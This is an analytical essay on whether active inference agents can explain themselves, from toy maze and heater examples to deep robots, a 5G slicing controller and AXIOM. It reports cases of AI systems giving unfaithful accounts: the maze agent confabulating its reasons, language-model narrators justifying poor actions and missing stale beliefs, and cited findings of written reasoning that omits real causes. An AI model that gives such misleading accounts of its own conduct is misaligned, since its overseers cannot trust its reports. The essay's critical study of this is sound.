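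The 2023 paper relies on Parr and Pezzulo's *Understanding, Explanation, and Active Inference* (2021) for its account of how an agent could report its own reasons. Their simulated agent starts in the centre of a maze with three arms. A reward lies in the left or the right arm, and a cue in the third arm shows which. The agent initially treats the two locations as equally likely. It goes to the cue, learns that the reward is on the right and goes there. It then answers a question about its first or second move by filling the blanks in a fixed sentence. For the first move, it answers that it did not know where the reward was, so it explored by going to the cue. For the second, it answers that it knew where the reward was and went to the right arm to find it. Both answers match the beliefs it held when it moved.

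The match depends on a simplified link between moves and motives that the designers wrote into the model. A slower, higher level of the model chooses the words using the lower level's conclusions about which moves the agent made and where the reward was. A first move to the cue goes with "did not know", and a move that ends at the reward counts as evidence that the agent knew where the reward was. An agent that went right on a guess and happened to find the reward would therefore tend to report that it had known.

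Parr and Pezzulo also questioned an agent that had not done the maze. It answered that it had not known where the reward was and had gone straight to the left arm to find it. This answer then served as evidence about what it had done, and when asked again, the agent said, consistently with its first answer, that it had guessed and guessed wrong. The model could not answer "I don't know", which the researchers list as something to add. They suggest that insight *is* confabulation, constrained by data to a greater or lesser degree. However, the higher level also biases the agent's choice of policy, so the states behind the explanation do help to cause the behaviour.

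Human introspection may be no better. *Introspective Access or Retrospective Inference?* describes an experiment in which 111 people reported mind wandering more often after trials where the experimenters had delayed a target. They seem to have inferred their state of mind partly from how the trial went. A machine that copies human introspection could copy this habit, and an auditor needs something more reliable.

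### Having the numbers and having a reason

Direct access gives a reader numbers, but an explanation has to identify the few that made the agent choose one action over another. The heater's 89% belief is not enough on its own to explain that choice.

In a model this small, a choice can be split exactly into its reasons. After the "cold" reading, the scores for heating and waiting differ by 1.22 nats, of which 1.08 comes from risk and 0.14 from ambiguity. Almost nine-tenths of the controller's leaning towards heat therefore comes from the prospect of another cold reading. Parr and Pezzulo add a third term for habit, so a choice in their model can be divided into the agent's preferences, the expected clarity of its observations and its habits. Anyone can change one entry, rerun the agent and see whether the explanation holds. For a large neural network, researchers have to build separate tools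 to approximate such a split. Any planner with explicit tables and a score made of separate terms would have the same advantage.

Rerunning the agent can also correct a plausible but misleading explanation, such as that the heater heated because it believed the room was cold. The "cold" reading did make heating more likely, at 77%, but after a "warm" reading the heater would still heat 52% of the time, because the reading might be wrong and no entry in any table penalizes heating. If it always took the most probable action, it would heat after either reading. A user who relied on the explanation would wrongly expect the heater to wait after a "warm" reading. Proponents could correctly reply that the tables let anyone discover this in seconds, but the user would first have to think of checking.

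*Active Inference* (2026), a paper on measuring agency in AI systems, makes the proponents' case differently, arguing that because the decision mechanism always optimises expected free energy, odd behaviour must come from a mis-specified belief, an unusual preference or a wrong assumption in the model. This is sensible debugging advice, though the list covers nearly everything in the agent. It also rules out the objective as a cause too quickly. In the grid world, agents ranked failing plans highest because of how the risk term treats uncertain predictions, and a designer who checked only the tables would have missed that.

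### Labels are assertions

The heater's computation doesn't use the word "cold", so renaming the two states "left" and "right" wouldn't change any of the numbers. *Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference* gives the standard tables a second set of descriptions from the philosophy of Edmund Husserl, in which A corresponds to background understanding and C to the fulfilment or frustration of expectations. The mathematics is equally consistent with both sets of descriptions.

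A designer who labels a variable is claiming that it tracks something in the world, and that claim can be false. Suppose an installer hangs the heater's thermometer beside the oven. The state labeled "warm" now tracks the oven's temperature. While someone is baking, the controller will report with confidence that the room is warm, which accurately describes its belief even if the room is cold.

Albarracin and colleagues point to neuroscience, where researchers have used active inference models to explain people's behaviour by their underlying beliefs. There, the model is a hypothesis about a brain, and choices that fit it badly are evidence against it. An engineered agent runs on the model, so the model describes the agent automatically. It remains uncertain whether the model's variables correspond to the world, and the models' success in neuroscience does not establish that they do.

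The paper also suggests that explainability could be scaled up through a standard for describing entities and their contexts, which a working group of the engineering body IEEE was developing. A common vocabulary would stop two designers from using "cold" for different temperatures, but it would not show whether an agent's belief matches what its label describes. Checking that requires comparing the belief with an independent measurement, where one exists. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, built an agent that tracks electricity demand in Germany and adjusts generation. They compared its belief about demand with the recorded figures and found an average error of about 403 megawatts, less than 1% of the grid's capacity. This supports the label "demand" for that agent's belief, at least over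 the 200 hours they checked.

The upper levels of the 2023 design are harder to check, because no instrument measures an agent's attention or awareness. A researcher could test whether the state labelled "attending to the thermometer" predicts how much a reading changes the agent's beliefs. A positive result would confirm the state's function. Calling the state "awareness" claims more, and it is unclear what observation would be evidence against that claim.

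### Longer printouts

The heater has two states and the maze only a few. For each action, table B has one number for each pair of current and next states, so its size grows with the square of the number of states. A kitchen robot that tracks twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether the tap is running, has about a million states. Its full B table would hold about a trillion numbers for each action, too many to read even with labels.

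Proponents avoid this by splitting the model into factors. Parr and Pezzulo represent the agent's location, the reward's position and the words of the conversation separately, so the model never has to list every combination. If each of the robot's features depends only on itself and two others, the trillion numbers shrink to 320 per action, which a patient person could check.

Beliefs get shorter in the same way, because agents often hold one belief per factor and treat the factors as independent, but this can lose information. Suppose the robot has observed enough to know that the keys are either in the drawer or in the coat, with even odds. If it stores these as separate factors, it believes "in the drawer, 50%" and "in the coat, 50%", which together imply a 25% chance that the keys are in neither place. The printout is faithful, since the robot plans with the same simplified beliefs,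 but those beliefs leave out the fact that the keys must be in one of the two places.

Short tables don't guarantee a short calculation either. In the grid world, the most probable plan often failed to account for the agent's move, and the true explanation involved 256 policies. Albarracin and colleagues propose an attention mechanism that weights the model's components by relevance, which would produce a shorter account. But a weight measures how much a component contributed to a mixture. To learn whether the decision would have changed without that component, someone has to remove it and run the agent again, and the paper's design does not include this check.

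### Putting beliefs into words

In the maze, the designers wrote every sentence the agent could produce. A large language model would let users ask what they like, but it would put a neural network between them and the tables. Albarracin and colleagues describe this arrangement as the agent talking to itself. However, the sentences would come from a separate system trained on other data, and nothing in the design forces them to agree with the tables. Some designers avoid translating tables into sentences by having the agent hold its beliefs in natural language from the start, which raises other problems.

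Raval and colleagues built a version of this arrangement on top of their electricity agent. At each step, a commercial language model received the agent's beliefs, forecast and chosen action, and wrote one sentence explaining the choice. All three models they tried wrote fluent explanations, but these usually justified poor actions and failed to flag beliefs that had become inaccurate.

Some of this was due to the set-up. The prompt asked why the agent had chosen the action, which assumes there was a good reason, and told the model to leave out the mathematics. The model also never saw the expected free energy of any action, the score by which the agent chose, so it had to supply a reason of its own. The researchers acknowledge the problem with the prompt, and they say that any system with an explicit probabilistic belief would have supported the same tests, so the result is more informative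 about language models than about active inference. They examined only twenty poor actions per model, all from about eight days of data. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, are old by 2026 standards.

Proponents could answer that the interface should receive the scores. In the heater example, the language model would get the 1.08 for risk and the 0.14 for ambiguity, and an ordinary program could check that its sentence named the larger one. An explicit belief makes this check possible. Raval and colleagues credit their agent with this property, since they could read off how far its belief had moved and then see whether the account mentioned it. A network's internal state would not have given them such a clear reference. This may be the best argument for the 2023 architecture, but it supports using the tables to check the sentences, while the paper presents the sentences as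 a way to understand the tables.

### Testing explanations on people

Researchers in explainable AI can test whether an explanation helps by giving it to some people and not others, then comparing how well the two groups predict the system or find the cause of its failures. On faithfulness, Raval and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues altered language models' inputs in ways that affected the answers, but the models' written reasoning did not mention the alteration. Raval and colleagues' own narrators averaged 72% in ordinary conditions on a quality score that combined a rubric, textual similarity and another language model's judgement, but an explanation can read well and score highly even if it is wrong.

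Studies of similar agents offer a template for testing explanations. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 70 people, of whom 37 received explanations and 33 did not. The agent gathers ingredients in a game and uses devices to complete a recipe, and participants had to work out which features of its surroundings had caused it to act wrongly. The researchers set out separate hypotheses about accuracy, satisfaction, trust and mental effort, which is important for safety because an explanation that raised trust without improving accuracy would make users worse off.

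*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) is closer to active inference in that its robots also keep explicit beliefs and goals. In its survey, 33 students and academics read about household robots doing unexpected things and rated the usefulness of six kinds of explanation, one of which was an extensive list of the robot's current beliefs. These ratings measure what people think would help them, which may differ from what lets them predict the robot.

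There appears to be no published user study of explanations from an active inference agent as of 2026. The nearest evaluation is the electricity experiment, in which only the researchers judged the text. They name this as a limitation and suggest that even about ten participants, trying to pick out the faulty accounts, would be informative. A trial of the 2023 architecture could show one group the tables, another the split into risk and ambiguity, and a third the narrated sentences, then ask all of them how the agent would respond to a new observation. For the heater, people who had read only that it believed the room was cold would probably mispredict its response to a "warm" reading.

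## Agents whose models are neural networks

The agents described so far are readable because a person listed and named their states. A heater needs two states and a small maze needs nine, but an agent that works from camera images or live network traffic would need far more than anyone could list. Some researchers therefore let neural networks learn the model, an approach called deep active inference. It is a hard test of the claim that the framework itself makes agents readable.

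### How fast the tables grow

Table A needs one number for every pairing of an observation with a hidden state. Table B needs a separate copy for every action, and each copy grows with the square of the number of states, as in the kitchen robot example. With k actions and m states, table B has k × m × m entries, as Torresan and colleagues set out.

A hypothetical radio mast serves three groups of customers. Its controller rates each group's demand as low, medium or high, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states. The controller divides the bandwidth among the groups in steps of 10% and picks one of three scheduling rules for each group, which gives 1,782 possible actions. The designer then adds more variables, each with three levels.

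| What the controller tracks for each group | Hidden states | Entries in B per action | Entries in B in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 27 | 729 | 1.3 million |
| Demand and signal quality | 729 | 531,441 | 947 million |
| Demand, signal quality and queue length | 19,683 | 387 million | 690 billion |

Each new variable multiplies the size of B by 729. Splitting the model into factors reduces this growth, as it did for the kitchen robot. If each variable depends only on the three variables in its own group, the 387 million entries per action in the last row shrink to 729. To factor the model, though, someone has to know what the variables are and which of them affect each other.

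Nobody writes table A by hand for an agent that sees through a camera. A small colour image of 64 by 80 pixels holds 15,360 numbers, each with 256 possible values. The number of possible images has about 37,000 digits, and table A would need a row for each image. A designer could give every pixel its own table, but would then have to specify how that pixel's colour depends on the position of everything in view.

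### Networks in place of tables

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A designer trains a network to calculate the probability of the next state from the present state and the action, instead of listing that probability for every case. Similar inputs usually give similar outputs, so the network can handle cases that weren't in its training data, though not always correctly.

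A deep active inference agent usually has three networks. One replaces table A and predicts observations from the hidden state. Another replaces B and predicts the next hidden state. The third takes an observation and outputs the approximate belief Q(s) in one pass, whereas the heater worked through Bayes' rule. Training adjusts all the weights to lower the variational free energy on recorded data. Machine learning researchers call the negative of this quantity the evidence lower bound, and they use it to train many models unrelated to active inference. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the difference in names to a neuroscience community with "its own vocabulary for standard ML concepts".

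*Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that uses neural networks as its model and controls simulated bodies. Until then, according to the paper, researchers had mostly applied active inference to toy problems. At each step, the agent generates many candidate sequences of actions, predicts with its learned dynamics where each one leads, and scores them. It repeats this several times, moving its search towards the sequences that scored best. Then it carries out the first action of the best sequence and starts again.

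The score combines the KL divergence between predicted and preferred rewards with the information the agent expects to gain about its own weights. The agent's uncertainty about the weights is represented by an ensemble, a set of networks that learn the same task separately. If one network predicts with certainty that a car will roll left and another that it will roll right, together they give even odds, and the agent expects to gain 0.69 nats by finding out which is right. If both networks predict even odds, the expected gain is zero because they make the same prediction.

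The approach worked well where exploration mattered. In a task where a car gets a reward only on reaching the top of a hill, the agent succeeded from its first attempt, while a version without the information term usually failed. In a ball-catching task it did no better than the alternatives, probably because random movements were enough to find the goal. After 100 episodes with a simulated running animal, it did better than soft actor-critic, a standard method that learns without a model of the world. In a maze with no rewards, it covered more ground than an agent that moved at random, which is a weak baseline.

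The goals in these experiments came from reward functions written by the benchmarks' designers. Tschantz and colleagues treated the reward as one more observation and gave the agent a preference distribution that favored receiving it. This is legitimate, since reward and log preference are interchangeable, but no user wrote any aims into the model.

### A robot that plans in pictures

Fujii and Murata (2025), in *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference with a Temporally Hierarchical World Model*, built a recent example. A robot arm moves coloured balls between a dish, a pot and a pan, and it can open or close the pot's lid. A camera sends it a 64-by-80 image five times a second. People first steered the arm by remote control through eight kinds of movement, such as carrying a ball from the dish to the pan, and the networks learned from the recordings. To choose a movement, the robot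 goes through five steps:

1. Its networks compress what the camera has seen into a hidden state. One part of the state changes slowly and another part reacts quickly to the latest image.
2. It considers 64 "abstract actions", each of which stands for a ten-second movement. A separate network worked these out from the recordings.
3. For each abstract action, it predicts the slow part of the state ten seconds later and turns the prediction into a picture.
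4. It compares each predicted picture with a goal picture of the outcome the user wants. The expected free energy is γ times the squared difference between the two, minus the information the robot expects to gain. The number γ sets how much the goal counts.
5. It carries out the movement with the lowest score.

The robot scores all 64 options in 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 72 milliseconds if it simulates every movement step by step. In 164 trials, the robot succeeded 70.7% of the time. A diffusion policy, a network that goes directly from images to movements, succeeded 24.4% of the time. The robot's success rate was 51.2% without the slow and fast parts, and 37.2% without the ten-second shortcut. These comparisons suggest that much of the advantage came from the organisation of the world model, which a planner that maximises reward could also use.

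The hidden state consists of 160 continuous numbers and twelve discrete variables. Fujii and Murata expected the slow part to record where the balls and the lid were, but they report no test of this. No variable stands for "the red ball is in the pot", so nobody can look up the probability that it is. If they retrained the robot from a different random start, the numbers would generally be arranged differently, and any labels worked out after the first training would no longer fit.

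The goal is easier to understand, since anyone can look at a picture and replace it with another. But the score counts every pixel, including those the user doesn't care about. Suppose someone leaves a cup on the table after taking the goal picture. If the robot predicts that a movement would knock the cup out of view, that movement gets a better score. The score can also give too little weight to something the user cares about if it takes up only a few pixels. In a simulated test, Fujii and Murata's system succeeded on 93.8% of drawer tasks but on none of the light bulb tasks, where the diffusion policy succeeded 52.6% of the time. They don't explain the failure, but a possible cause is that switching a small bulb changes too little of the picture. Over all eight simulated tasks, the two systems were nearly level, at 37.5% and 34.8%.

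Anyone can still print the terms of the free energy when an agent's model is a neural network. In one scene, a lid kept the robot from seeing whether a pot contained a red ball. Fujii and Murata compared the scores for moving a blue ball to its goal and for opening the lid, at two values of γ.

| γ | Move the blue ball | Open the lid | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42,100 | 145,000 | Move the ball |
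| 0.0001 | −4.67 | −6.11 | Open the lid |

If the robot's predictions were the same in both rows, these figures imply that it expected to gain 4.7 nats from moving the ball and 6.3 from opening the lid, and that its choice would switch at a γ of about 0.0015. That threshold cannot be guessed from the goal picture. Fujii and Murata set γ by hand, which they list as a limitation.

According to the printout, the robot opened the lid because it expected to gain about 1.5 nats more information about some unnamed variables. An observer would say it was checking for the red ball. That is probably correct, but the observer would have inferred it from the scene rather than from the printout.

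The predicted pictures are the readable part of this design. Most failures came from wrong predictions. For example, the robot would choose a movement that set down a ball it had never picked up. In one case it predicted red balls on both the dish and the pan when the scene contained only a blue one. Someone who saw that picture before the arm moved could have stopped the arm. Fujii and Murata could not read the cause of the error from the weights, so they had to go back to their recordings, where nobody had demonstrated that movement with an empty pot.

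### A controller for a mobile network

Basaran, Maier and Dressler (2026) make a stronger claim in *BRAIN*, describing their controller as "intrinsically explainable". It runs part of a mobile network divided into *slices*, virtual networks that share one radio cell but are meant to provide different kinds of service. One slice carries video and needs high data rates, another carries control signals and needs short delays, and the third carries short sensor messages that must arrive reliably.

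Every few tens of milliseconds, the controller receives each slice's data rate, queue length and number of data blocks delivered, and updates its belief about the hidden condition of the slices. Each possible action divides the bandwidth among the slices and sets a scheduling rule for each one. The controller predicts the next observations under each action, computes the action's expected free energy, and takes the action with the lowest value. It logs its belief, the expected free energy of every action and its choice, so an operator could see how close the decision was.

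The testbed was a private 5G network with real radio equipment. It had one base station and two user devices, one a commercial modem and the other a software imitation. This is more realistic than most tests of active inference agents, though far smaller than a commercial network. In a shorter workshop paper on the same system, Basaran and colleagues report that the system's mean reward was 28.3% higher than that of the best of three reinforcement learning agents.

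The abstracts of both papers present 28.3% as a gain in robustness to changes in traffic. The longer paper does test a sudden surge, comparing the controller with five reinforcement learning agents and a fixed rule. Basaran and colleagues report that their controller lost the least service quality and recovered fastest, but they give no figures for either result. None of the five learning agents uses a model of the network, so the comparison can't separate the benefits of active inference from those of planning with any model.

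The results for individual slices are mixed. The video slice ran at a steady 3.9 to 4.0 megabits per second, better than with the other agents. For the control slice, the researchers report a median bandwidth share above 88%, but the controller sets that share itself, and it is only an indirect measure of delay. For the sensor slice, the median in the workshop paper was about 60 blocks per second, against 70 to 80 for the other agents. Basaran and colleagues interpret this as a faster response to bursts of traffic, but a lower median means that fewer blocks typically got through. In the longer paper, they report a modest advantage for their controller on this measure.

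Basaran and colleagues write that active inference does not need an externally defined reward function. Yet they encode the priorities of the slices into the agent's "reward (or utility) function", and they plot its reward during training. An operator who wanted to change the priorities would therefore face the same problem as the designer of the delivery robot. They say that they tested how sensitive the controller is to a badly specified preference, but their evaluation contains no results from those tests.

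The controller's beliefs are easy to follow. Heat maps show the probability that demand on each slice is low, medium or high. The belief about the video slice, for instance, becomes less certain after demand drops and then settles on "medium". But the researchers chose and named those three levels, and a model with three levels for each slice fits the first row of the table above, since it is small enough to write as tables. The researchers call their model deep without describing its network, so it is unclear how much of the belief a neural network produces. The heat maps are evidence that people can read beliefs about states that people have named, which the heater example already showed. We can't tell from them whether anyone could read states that a network had found for itself.

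The heat maps also do not show that the labels are accurate. The researchers ran the testbed, so they could have measured how often the belief matched the real demand, as Raval and colleagues did for the electricity agent, but they do not report that figure.

The free-energy terms are harder to interpret than the beliefs. For the video slice, the expected information gain falls over time while the preference cost rises. The preference cost is the same as the risk term, so its rise means that the controller's chosen action is predicted to miss the targets by more. Basaran and colleagues take the two trends to mean that the controller has finished exploring and started to pursue its targets, but an operator could reasonably see the same plot as a warning.

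The papers are also inconsistent about how the terms combine. The algorithm subtracts the information gain, but one of the formulas adds it. Suppose one action has a preference cost of 0.5 and an information gain of 0.4, while another has a cost of 0.3 and no gain. The controller picks the action with the lowest score, so it chooses the first action if the algorithm scores it at 0.1, but would choose the second if it used the formula, which scores the first at 0.9. The algorithm matches the description in the text, so the formula is probably a mistake, but an operator who used it to check the log would conclude that the controller kept choosing the wrong action.

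No network operators took part in the evaluation; Basaran and colleagues interpreted the plots themselves. In their review of earlier work, they write that the built-in explainability of active inference "has yet to be concretely validated", citing the 2023 proposal by Albarracin and colleagues. Researchers could test it on Basaran and colleagues' system by inserting a fault, such as a wrong reading of queue length, and comparing how quickly operators find it with and without the log.

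### Millidge's retrospective

Beren Millidge, the second author of the 2020 paper, spent his doctorate trying to scale up active inference and concluded that he had misunderstood the problem. He explains why in a blog post, *A Retrospective on Active Inference* (2024). He and Tschantz also co-authored the VERSES white paper with Friston and colleagues.

When Millidge started, active inference agents could solve only small grid worlds. He expected deep learning methods to fix this, and they did, with results similar to those of deep reinforcement learning. He came to think that it makes little sense to ask whether active inference scales, because at its most abstract it treats rewards as probabilities and infers what to do, which sets no limit on size. The limit came from the generative models in early papers, which used tables of discrete states. The tables made the calculations nearly exact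 but confined the agents to tiny worlds. Replacing them with neural networks removed that limit, along with most of the difference from reinforcement learning. Researchers could move algorithms from one framework to the other, and active inference had "no particular secret sauce" for practical tasks.

The post is one researcher's judgement, and he says his knowledge of the literature dates from 2020 and 2021. The later systems do not clearly contradict him. Fujii and Murata's robot beat its rival by a wide margin on the table-top tasks, but their own comparisons suggest that the advantage came from the structure of the world model. The TU Berlin controller was compared only with agents that had no model.

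Millidge was writing about performance, but his account is also relevant to explainability. The tables that limited the size of the early agents also made them readable, so we can learn little about a large agent from a demonstration on a small one. He still sees promise in structured models that allow more efficient inference than ordinary neural network training, and he calls attempts to scale them up commendable.

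### Networks that only speed up inference

Some leading proponents accept that neural networks can make models harder to interpret. In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024), Da Costa, Gavenčiak, Friston and colleagues look for a family of models that is flexible enough for the natural world and still interpretable. They mention that an agent could learn complicated motion with neural networks, but write in a footnote that this "would likely hinder interpretability".

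Da Costa and colleagues prefer to model complicated motion by combining simple pieces. On a pool table, for example, one simple equation describes a ball rolling freely and others describe it bouncing off a wall. A discrete state records which equation applies. A person can read that state, which keeps the model understandable, but more complicated motion requires more pieces. Da Costa and colleagues say only that models of this kind "may be interpretable".

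Proponents can reply to much of this section that a network can be used to *amortise* inference, meaning that it learns to guess the answer a slower calculation would reach. The structured model keeps its named variables, and the network only makes it faster to use. Da Costa and colleagues compare amortised inference and the slower calculation to fast and slow thinking in people.

Suppose a network learns to produce the heater controller's belief and, after a "cold" reading, gives an 80% probability that the room is cold. Bayes' rule gives 89%. Because the controller still has its tables, a program can compute the free energy of the network's answer, which is 0.83 nats, compared with 0.80 for the exact answer. In a large model the exact answer is too hard to compute, but a program can improve the network's belief with a slower method and measure how far the free energy falls. A large fall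 means that the network's guess was poor. "Cold" also keeps its meaning, because table A still defines how a cold room affects the thermometer.

This reply is sound for agents built that way, but it doesn't cover deep active inference as most researchers practise it. In Fujii and Murata's robot the networks are the model, so there are no tables to check them against. The reply also depends on what the network speeds up. If it estimates beliefs, the agent still chooses its actions by the free-energy scores, which explain the choice. If it predicts actions, the scores only describe which actions a slower planner would have chosen, and someone has to run that planner to find out whether the network picks the same ones.

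## A model learned from games without neural networks: AXIOM

With the agents described so far, designers seem to have to choose between small tables with named states and neural networks that can handle images. AXIOM, which researchers at VERSES published in 2025, is the strongest attempt to avoid this choice. It learns to play simple video games from screen pixels and stores what it learns as objects, object types and rules of motion, without neural networks.

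Designers usually built earlier active inference agents by hand for a single task. In *AXIOM*, Heins, Van de Maele, Tschantz and colleagues (2025) instead wanted one design that could learn many games and still be interpretable. Tschantz had earlier led the 2020 work on agents whose models were neural networks.

### Objects, types, motions and situations

AXIOM's model consists of four mixture models. A mixture model sorts data into clusters, each with its own typical values and spread.

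| Part | What it sorts | Maximum number of clusters | Who says what a cluster means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot model | Pixels into objects | 32 | The designers, who decided that an object has a position, a colour and a size |
| Identity model | Objects into types | 32 | Nobody, until a person looks at the members |
| Transition model | Movements into linear rules | 500 | Nobody, until a person works out the rule |
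| Recurrent model | Situations into groups that predict the next movement and the reward | 5,000 | The designers chose the features, but nobody names the groups |

The slot model represents each pixel as five numbers, three for its colour and two for its position on the screen, and assigns it to an object. Each object is in effect a coloured blob described by ten numbers: two each for position, velocity and size, three for colour, and a counter for how long it has been out of sight. The identity model then groups objects of similar colour and size into types, so what the agent learns about one falling rock applies to every rock.

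The transition model predicts where an object goes next with a rule of the form:

next state = D × present state + b

D is a matrix and b is a list of constants. In an invented example, a ball falls at 0.04 units per frame. In free flight, D adds this velocity to the position and leaves the velocity unchanged. For a bounce, D multiplies the vertical velocity by −1. The agent describes complicated motion by switching between simple rules like these, much like the pool table model that Da Costa and colleagues favour.

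The recurrent model determines when an object switches from one motion rule to another. Each of its clusters represents a kind of situation, defined by an object's type, position and speed, the type of object near it, and the player's action. The cluster stores the probability of each motion rule and each reward in that situation. When a ball meets a paddle, the matching clusters should give a high probability to a bounce.

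AXIOM adds clusters as it plays. For each new piece of data y, it computes how well each existing cluster c explains it:

ℓ(c) = E_Q[ln p(y | c)]

The data point joins the best-scoring cluster if the score reaches a threshold set by the designers. Otherwise the agent starts a new cluster. By itself, this rule would produce a separate cluster for nearly every event, so every 500 frames the agent tries merging similar clusters in the recurrent model. It generates test data from its own model and keeps a merger if the merged version predicts the reward and the next motion rule at least as well. For example, if the player has lost a ball at three points along the bottom of the screen, merging lets the agent expect a penalty anywhere along the bottom, including places where no ball has fallen.

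### The game supplies the goals

To choose a move, AXIOM samples 512 sequences of actions, each 32 steps long, and simulates each one three times in its learned model. It scores each sequence by adding the predicted reward to 0.1 times the expected information gain, counting later steps slightly less, and takes the first action of the highest-scoring sequence.

The game gives AXIOM a reward of +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. AXIOM has no preference distribution like table C for a user to fill in. Whoever wrote the game's scoring chose the agent's aims, as in the neural-network experiments on reward benchmarks.

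Heins and colleagues' equation for expected free energy contains the log probability of the reward, which resembles a preference term, but their planning procedure sums the predicted reward itself. The equation also has a sign error that, taken literally, would make the agent avoid informative plans, but their results show that it seeks them. An auditor would therefore have to check the published code to know what the agent maximises.

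A reader can see where a trained AXIOM agent predicts it will gain or lose points, because its recurrent model stores the reward with each situation. Changing the agent's goals would probably mean changing the game's scoring and letting the agent relearn which situations earn points. The AXIOM paper reports no such experiment.

The merging test is also a problem because it depends only on rewards and movements. In a game where the player can walk across a flower bed at normal speed and without losing points, the clusters for walking on flowers and on grass would make the same predictions. The agent could therefore merge them, and its model of what happens when the player moves would no longer distinguish flowers from grass. A designer who later wanted to protect the flowers would have no separate cluster to penalize. The delivery robot had the same problem because its designer left out a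 state, whereas here the learning procedure could remove one.

### Collisions for the sake of information

Proponents say that expected free energy makes agents both cautious and curious. Heins and colleagues ran AXIOM with and without its information term. Its average score was higher without the term in eight of the ten games, although most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

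The difference was largest in *Cross*, where the player has to cross an eight-lane road and loses a point for each collision with a car. The full agent averaged −68 points. The agent without the information term stopped trying to cross after a few collisions and averaged −7, the best result in that game. The researchers explain that early collisions provide a lot of information, so the full agent repeats them. Even with a weight of only 0.1, the information term outweighed the lost points.

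Refusing to cross isn't a good solution either, since the goal is to reach the other side. But the comparison is further evidence that an agent's caution depends on numbers its designers choose, which here are the cost of a collision and the weight on information.

Merging also affected the agent's curiosity. Switching it off raised the average score in *Cross* from −68 to −34. Every position on the road then had its own cluster, so rarely visited places such as the far side counted as informative, which drew the agent across. With merging, moving safely up the road became one familiar situation, and hitting a new car was more informative. In *Gold* and *Hunt*, however, switching merging off lowered the scores from 190 to 45 and from 206 to 48.

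So the agent's behavior depends partly on how finely the model divides the world, even if the reward and the weight on information stay the same.

### A readable type of model and a readable trained model

AXIOM is more readable than the neural networks of the previous section because a person can say in advance what each kind of number in it stands for. Once it is trained, though, a person can only partly work out from the finished numbers what the agent believes and what it will do.

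The objects are the easiest part to read because the designers fixed the link between an object's ten numbers and the pixels. Training cannot change this link, so the numbers for position always represent position. Heins and colleagues demonstrate this with *Impact*, a copy of the arcade game Breakout. They draw the agent's predictions for the next 32 steps as coloured objects moving across the screen, and they plot the recurrent model's clusters by position, coloured by expected reward. A red cluster lies at the bottom, where the player loses a point for missing the ball.

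They also changed the model and checked the result, which is a test that an explanation should pass. Halfway through training, they recoloured everything on the screen. AXIOM usually treated the recoloured objects as new, and its scores dropped until it had relearned how they behaved. The researchers then set the identity model to use only shape. In games such as *Explode*, where the player catches falling bombs in a bucket, the agent recognised the objects again and the drop disappeared. Using only shape made no difference in *Hunt* and *Fruits*, where good and bad objects have the same shape. A person who understood the identity model would predict both outcomes, whereas nobody would know which weights to change in a typical neural network to make it ignore colour.

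This is the best evidence of readability in any of the cases so far, but it concerns colour and shape, which the designers built in. The learned parts need more interpretation. The types are only numbered, so a person has to look at their members to see that one is the bomb. The label that person gives a type can also become wrong. The recolouring in *Explode* gave the bomber the player's old colour, yellow, and AXIOM assigned it to the type it had used for the player. An operator who had labelled that type "player" would have mistaken the bomber for the player.

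Motion rules raise a different problem, because several rules can fit the same event. In the invented bounce, the ball's vertical velocity changes from −0.04 to +0.04, which could come from multiplying by −1 or adding 0.08. For a ball falling at 0.06, the first rule predicts a return at full speed and the second a return at 0.02. A person who watched one bounce could label either rule "bounce", and would have to read D and b to know which one the agent had learned. AXIOM also never adjusts a motion rule after creating it. If a rule is too narrow, the agent has to add others, so a single idea like "bounce" could end up spread over several rules.

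The red cluster in *Impact* links a place on the screen with a lost point. The researchers take it to mean that the agent expects a punishment when the player misses the ball. But if the game were altered so that a floor returned the ball, an agent that had learned only this link would still expect to lose a point there.

AXIOM's size also limits how explainable it is. A trained AXIOM has between 0.3 and 1.6 million parameters, far fewer than the 420 million of DreamerV3, the Google DeepMind agent it was compared with. Even so, reading the smallest version at one parameter per second would take three and a half days. Each decision also rests on about 49,000 simulated steps. A program can show the winning sequence as a short film, which is probably the most useful explanation available, but the film doesn't show why the other 511 sequences lost.

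VERSES claimed in its publicity that AXIOM has "full interpretability that black-box neural nets lack" and that this aligned it with regulatory requirements. The paper supports only the narrower claim that its authors could interpret their own plots. It reports no study in which other people used the model to predict the agent's moves or find a fault.

### Renormalising generative models

A year before AXIOM, Friston, Heins and colleagues tried another way to scale up active inference. *From pixels to planning* (2024) introduces renormalising generative models, which keep the discrete tables and stack them in levels. The lowest level describes small patches of an image over short times. The next level groups neighbouring patches, assigns a separate state to each combination that occurs, and treats a sequence of lower states as one event. Repeating this step produces states that cover the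 whole image and longer stretches of time. The team uses these models to classify, compress and generate data, and to plan.

This keeps the tables manageable because the model needs entries only for combinations that have occurred. If each patch in a group of four can look ten different ways, there are 10,000 possible combinations, but a particular game may show only thirty of them.

*Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference* (2026), a guide for people who want to inspect or rebuild the method, calls discrete models "especially transparent" because all their parts are ordinary probability tables. That describes the type of model, but the states in a trained one still need interpretation. A high-level state might be number 17 of 30, defined only by the set of lower states it stands for. A person can trace it down to the pixels and look at the resulting picture, which is more than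 a neural network's hidden state usually allows. But the person still has to decide whether the state means "the ball is about to be lost" or merely "the ball is low".

AXIOM's method of growing a model and then simplifying it comes from this line of work. Its designers added the assumption that the world consists of objects with continuous positions and speeds. This makes AXIOM's states easier to name, but the design suits a narrower range of problems.

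### Ten small games

Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM on Gameworld 10k, a set of ten games that they built for the purpose with help from a large language model. Each agent had ten runs, with 10,000 steps per game. In six games, AXIOM had a higher average than both DreamerV3 and BBF, another agent designed to learn from little data. It tied with the better of the two in *Aviate* and *Jump* and came last in *Cross* and *Drive*. Heins and colleagues nevertheless write in the text that AXIOM did as well or better in every game.

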